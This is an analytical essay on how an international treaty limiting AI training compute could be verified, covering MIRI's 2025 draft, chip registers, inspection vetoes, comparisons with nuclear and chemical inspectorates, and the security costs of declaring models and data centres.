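*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft MIRI published in November 2025, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban training AI with more than 10^24 operations until people know how to build much more capable AI safely.

Each member would have 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The register would give the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Members would have to update it at least every 90 days. They would have to announce any transfer of chips 14 days in advance and wait for approval from the treaty's technical body. Broken chips would stay on the register and count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

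The limit for clusters is more than 6,000 times lower than in the American order of 2023, and the MIRI draft acknowledges that it would be hard to enforce. By its estimates, governments would find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. Whether they could find sites with 1,000 is uncertain, and searches would probably become quite difficult below 100. One option in the draft is to start with the largest sites, giving states ten days to declare those with more than 100,000 chips and another 30 for those above 10,000. That would match what inspectors can find but also give a dishonest state more time to set up hidden sites.

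The draft's 16-chip limit is aimed at training. The draft estimates that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach the banned 10^24. The limit does much less to stop someone from running a finished model. Sixteen H100s are enough to run the 1.05-terabyte model described earlier, and because the register covers only clusters above that size, a holder could run a hidden copy without declaring any chips.

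The draft requires members to report new training runs above 10^22 operations before they begin, with the code, the data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve each run in writing, and the technical body could ask for snapshots during training and for the final model. This would create a good production record for models trained after the treaty took effect. But the draft contains no register of weights, and the production record would not show who had copied a model since.

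Older models are a bigger gap. By the MIRI draft's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24-operation limit by mid-2025. Many have open weights, and the draft calls it infeasible to stop people from using them. It would instead ban using more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further. A state could therefore truthfully declare all its large clusters and still lawfully keep dozens of models that it would no longer be allowed to build.

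An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would have states prohibit the possession of any AI system above 10^24 operations, for civilian or military use, without requiring a list of existing systems. States would have to declare only the amount and location of large concentrations of advanced chips, and would negotiate rules for independent investigators later. Anyone who had downloaded a large open-weight model would be breaking the ban, but the chip declaration would give inspectors almost no way to find out.

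MIRI focuses on hardware because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, whereas AI chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and TSMC's most advanced machines come only from the Dutch company ASML.

The choice also depends on timing. The draft could concentrate on preventing new models because it took the view, in August 2025, that simply running existing ones would do little to advance the creation of superintelligence. It warns that once someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, governments will need to control its use as well. AI has advanced considerably since August 2025, so a treaty signed today might need the information about weights that the draft leaves out.

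None of these arrangements asks how many copies of a model exist:

| | US order of 2023 | EU AI Act | New York register | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models or training runs | Models above 10^26 operations | Models above 10^25 | None; the company registers | New runs above 10^22 |
| Who possesses the weights | Developers had to report it | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested |
| Number of copies | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested |
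| Location of chips | Clusters of about 100,000 H100s | Not requested | Not requested | Clusters above 16 H100s |
| Who can check | Commerce Department | AI Office | State office and attorney general | American and Chinese inspectors |

### A veto over inspections

Under the MIRI draft, any member could request a challenge inspection, but the request would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council that would at first consist only of the United States and China. Either country could therefore block an inspection of its own or an ally's territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, and the accused state takes no part in the decision.

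After approval, the draft would require the accused state to open the site within 24 hours, compared with up to five days under the chemical treaty. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search vehicles and people leaving it. Moving thousands of chips in that time would be hard, but the state would have ample time to copy a file and wipe the original. No member would have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, and the inspected state would have to approve the inspectors.

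There is a case for the veto, because neither the United States nor China is likely to join a treaty that lets smaller countries send inspectors into its military data centres. In addition to challenge inspections, the draft has the two powers each run their own verification with their intelligence services and receive everything that the technical body learns. If American satellites spotted an undeclared data centre in China, China could veto an inspection, but the United States would still know about the site.

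This arrangement is much less attractive to other countries. A third country would have to send its chip register to two powers that might be its rivals, but would have no vote on whether inspectors may visit those powers. The two powers could add other countries to the council, though each new member would also get a veto.

### Adapting the old inspectorates

The people who make the most developed case for borrowing from existing agencies would copy some of their tools but not the whole institution. Krawec compared 24 IAEA verification tools with possible equivalents for AI. She proposes a confidential list of the hardware in each data centre, including chips, memory, storage and cooling systems, as the equivalent of a nuclear operator's itemised list of material. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand it.

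Krawec is more optimistic about measures that need no treaty. Independent researchers could start a public database of AI news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments, modelled on the IAEA's database of public sources. She also suggests that developers expand the reports they already publish about new models to cover compute use, incidents and outside audits. If a developer's report conflicted with the database, someone could investigate.

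*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, looks for lessons in a database of 99 verification arrangements from 33 treaties. It found that states inspected each other in 95 percent of the arrangements in two-party treaties, while almost half the arrangements in treaties with many members used inspectors from an international organisation. Mutual inspection is hard to organise across hundreds of possible pairs of states, and a rival's findings are easier to dismiss as political than a neutral body's.

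One proposal would create an agency with institutions modelled on the OPCW and a technical design modelled on the CTBTO, which monitors nuclear tests through 337 facilities worldwide. The agency would rely first on continuous data about electricity, chip exports and cloud services, with visits as a backup. The proposal's most original idea is that an unexplained jump in computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make the accusation. According to the proposal, challenge inspections now go unused when the violator has a powerful protector.

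An automatic trigger would remove the veto in the MIRI draft, and it seems a sensible answer to almost three decades without a chemical challenge inspection. Someone would still have to decide how sensitive to make it. If it were too sensitive, inspectors would spend their time on climate simulations and equipment faults, but a less sensitive trigger would miss smaller violations. Even the best setting would miss a model stored on an unplugged drive. It can also be easier to learn from past treaties which arrangements governments accepted than which ones caught cheats.

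### The case against an IAEA for AI

Many writers reject the nuclear comparison altogether. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis published *The Nuclear Governance Model Won't Work for AI* with the British institute Chatham House in 2023, and Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later called non-proliferation "the wrong framework". According to Krawec, these critics often point to differences in the technology, in how enforceable the rules are, and in the role of states. She finds their arguments too general to settle whether particular tools would work.

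The critics' case is stronger when applied to declarations. The IAEA relies mainly on material balances, which can't reveal a copied file. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires the fullest declarations from countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and China have the most to declare in AI, and the IAEA has never verified either country's weapons stockpile. Adapting IAEA safeguards to AI would therefore mean applying them to the kind of state that the treaty exempts.

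Even supporters concede some of this. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that a chemical inspector can check whether a substance is present, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. The same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. They add that AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while the chemical treaty's procedures from 1997 still largely apply.

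Hiring would be difficult too. By their figures, inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Without staff who understand training runs, an agency is unlikely to notice when a company has falsified its account of one.

These objections count heavily against an inventory of copies but are less convincing against a chip register, since chips are physical objects with serial numbers. Many people who doubt the nuclear comparison could therefore still support declaring hardware and training runs. The MIRI draft takes this approach, as does the example that Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, uses to examine the problem.

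Daley imagines the United States and China announcing every training run above a certain size before it starts. Neither country would have to stop developing AI. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter, and a joint body would compare them with chip inventories and ask for access if it found a discrepancy. Each government would get some warning of what the other was building. With compute accounting, inspectors could also estimate how much undeclared training the declared chips might have done.

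A warning comes too late once someone has copied the finished model, so Daley wants checks during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or loss of access to the other side's market. By the same reasoning, a yearly list of finished models would usually arrive too late to serve as a warning, even if every entry were accurate.

But training compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Training keeps getting more efficient, and some newer models give better answers when they use more compute after training. Daley acknowledges that the rule would have to keep changing. He also doubts that governments would accept it if one of them expected a small lead to become permanent, because the leader would lose part of its advantage by giving a warning.

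### What a declaration gives away

Daley mainly argues that better monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. To confirm that a training run stayed below its limit, inspectors might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. From this they could also learn how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites work for its armed forces. He draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures a rival can also show it where to strike.

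Making the reports less detailed only partly solves the problem. From a series of simple reports, a rival might learn how often a laboratory starts a new experiment, and it could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and chip purchases. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so a cautious government would have to assume the worst about what the rival might eventually learn.

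Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to share less, making others less sure that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. He compares this with the long dispute over a complete ban on nuclear tests. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. Opponents of a ban stressed how small the signal might become, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig such a cavity unnoticed. Both sides had technical arguments, but they couldn't determine from the science alone how much risk was acceptable.

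Daley proposes modest remedies. The inspected state should be able to verify what inspectors collect, keep and pass on, and experts from both sides should test the equipment before negotiators take fixed positions. The Group of Scientific Experts set a precedent by developing and testing methods for monitoring nuclear explosions before governments agreed on a treaty. That work took two decades, which Daley considers far too slow for AI.

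Declaring model weights also raises the risk of theft. A missile silo is hard to steal from even if everyone knows where it is, but a thief needs to reach only one badly protected copy of a model. Suppose a developer stores a model at 12 sites, and a break-in would succeed 1 percent of the time at 11 of them and 20 percent of the time at the last. A thief who knows only the addresses and picks one at random has less than a 3 percent chance of success. A thief who has a declaration describing each site's protection can choose the weakest site and has a 20 percent chance.

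The office that receives the declarations also becomes a target. The Congressional Research Service raises this concern about the American order of 2026, because gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. Jenner & Block advises developers to insist on legal and technical protection before they hand anything over. Cryptographic commitments would reduce the danger, but inspectors would know less about where to look.

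Chip registers carry a military risk. One advantage the MIRI draft gives for having a few large, declared sites is that they are easier to watch and, if necessary, to disable. The draft would also permit narrow military action, as a last resort, against a state that tried to build superintelligence. A government that joined would therefore be telling possible attackers where its sites are. Fear of attack may explain Iran's secrecy about its uranium, and it could also lead a state to leave its most important data centre off the register.

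### Why an incomplete declaration may still be useful

Supporters of partial declarations value them as a legal and political commitment, and don't claim that they would reveal every hidden copy. A company that has signed a false list has lied to the authorities and can no longer say that nobody asked. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is a crime. An employee who finds an undeclared model then has evidence of a specific offence, and the manager who signed the list has a personal reason to get it right.

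The MIRI draft extends this idea to states. It would protect people who report false declarations, cancel any contract that forbids them to speak, and offer them and their families asylum. If the Executive Council agreed that a state had cheated, it could require more monitoring, demand that the state give up chips, or call for sanctions. The veto is again the weakness, because the United States and China could each block penalties against themselves.

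A regular exchange can also reduce misunderstandings between governments that are mostly honest. If each knows roughly how many large models the other has and what they are for, a sudden release is less likely to look like preparation for an attack. The MIRI draft includes such exchanges in a staged plan, offered as one possible path rather than a recommendation. In the second stage, the United States and China would make confidential yearly disclosures about their "high-consequence" AI systems. They would describe each system's purpose and abilities, the hardware that runs it, and the location and capacity of their data centres, but would not hand over weights or algorithms. Other countries could voluntarily report how many large models they have.

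This would be the nearest thing in the plan to a declaration of model holdings. A yearly description could be detailed enough to expose some lies, for instance if a government declared one military model and a defector described three. It would reveal little about copies. An incomplete list could also reassure people more than it should, as Libya's did for almost eight years. Such a list is best used as a set of claims to test, and governments would have to resist presenting it as proof that nothing else exists.

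The United States and China haven't gone that far. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and what it called a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune, and the two sides planned another exchange by November. The only publicly known results are the incident channel and the agreement to keep talking, and there is no public sign that either government has offered the other a list of its models, chips or data centres. The incident channel lets one government warn the other about a model that is already causing trouble, but doesn't require either to declare its models beforehand.
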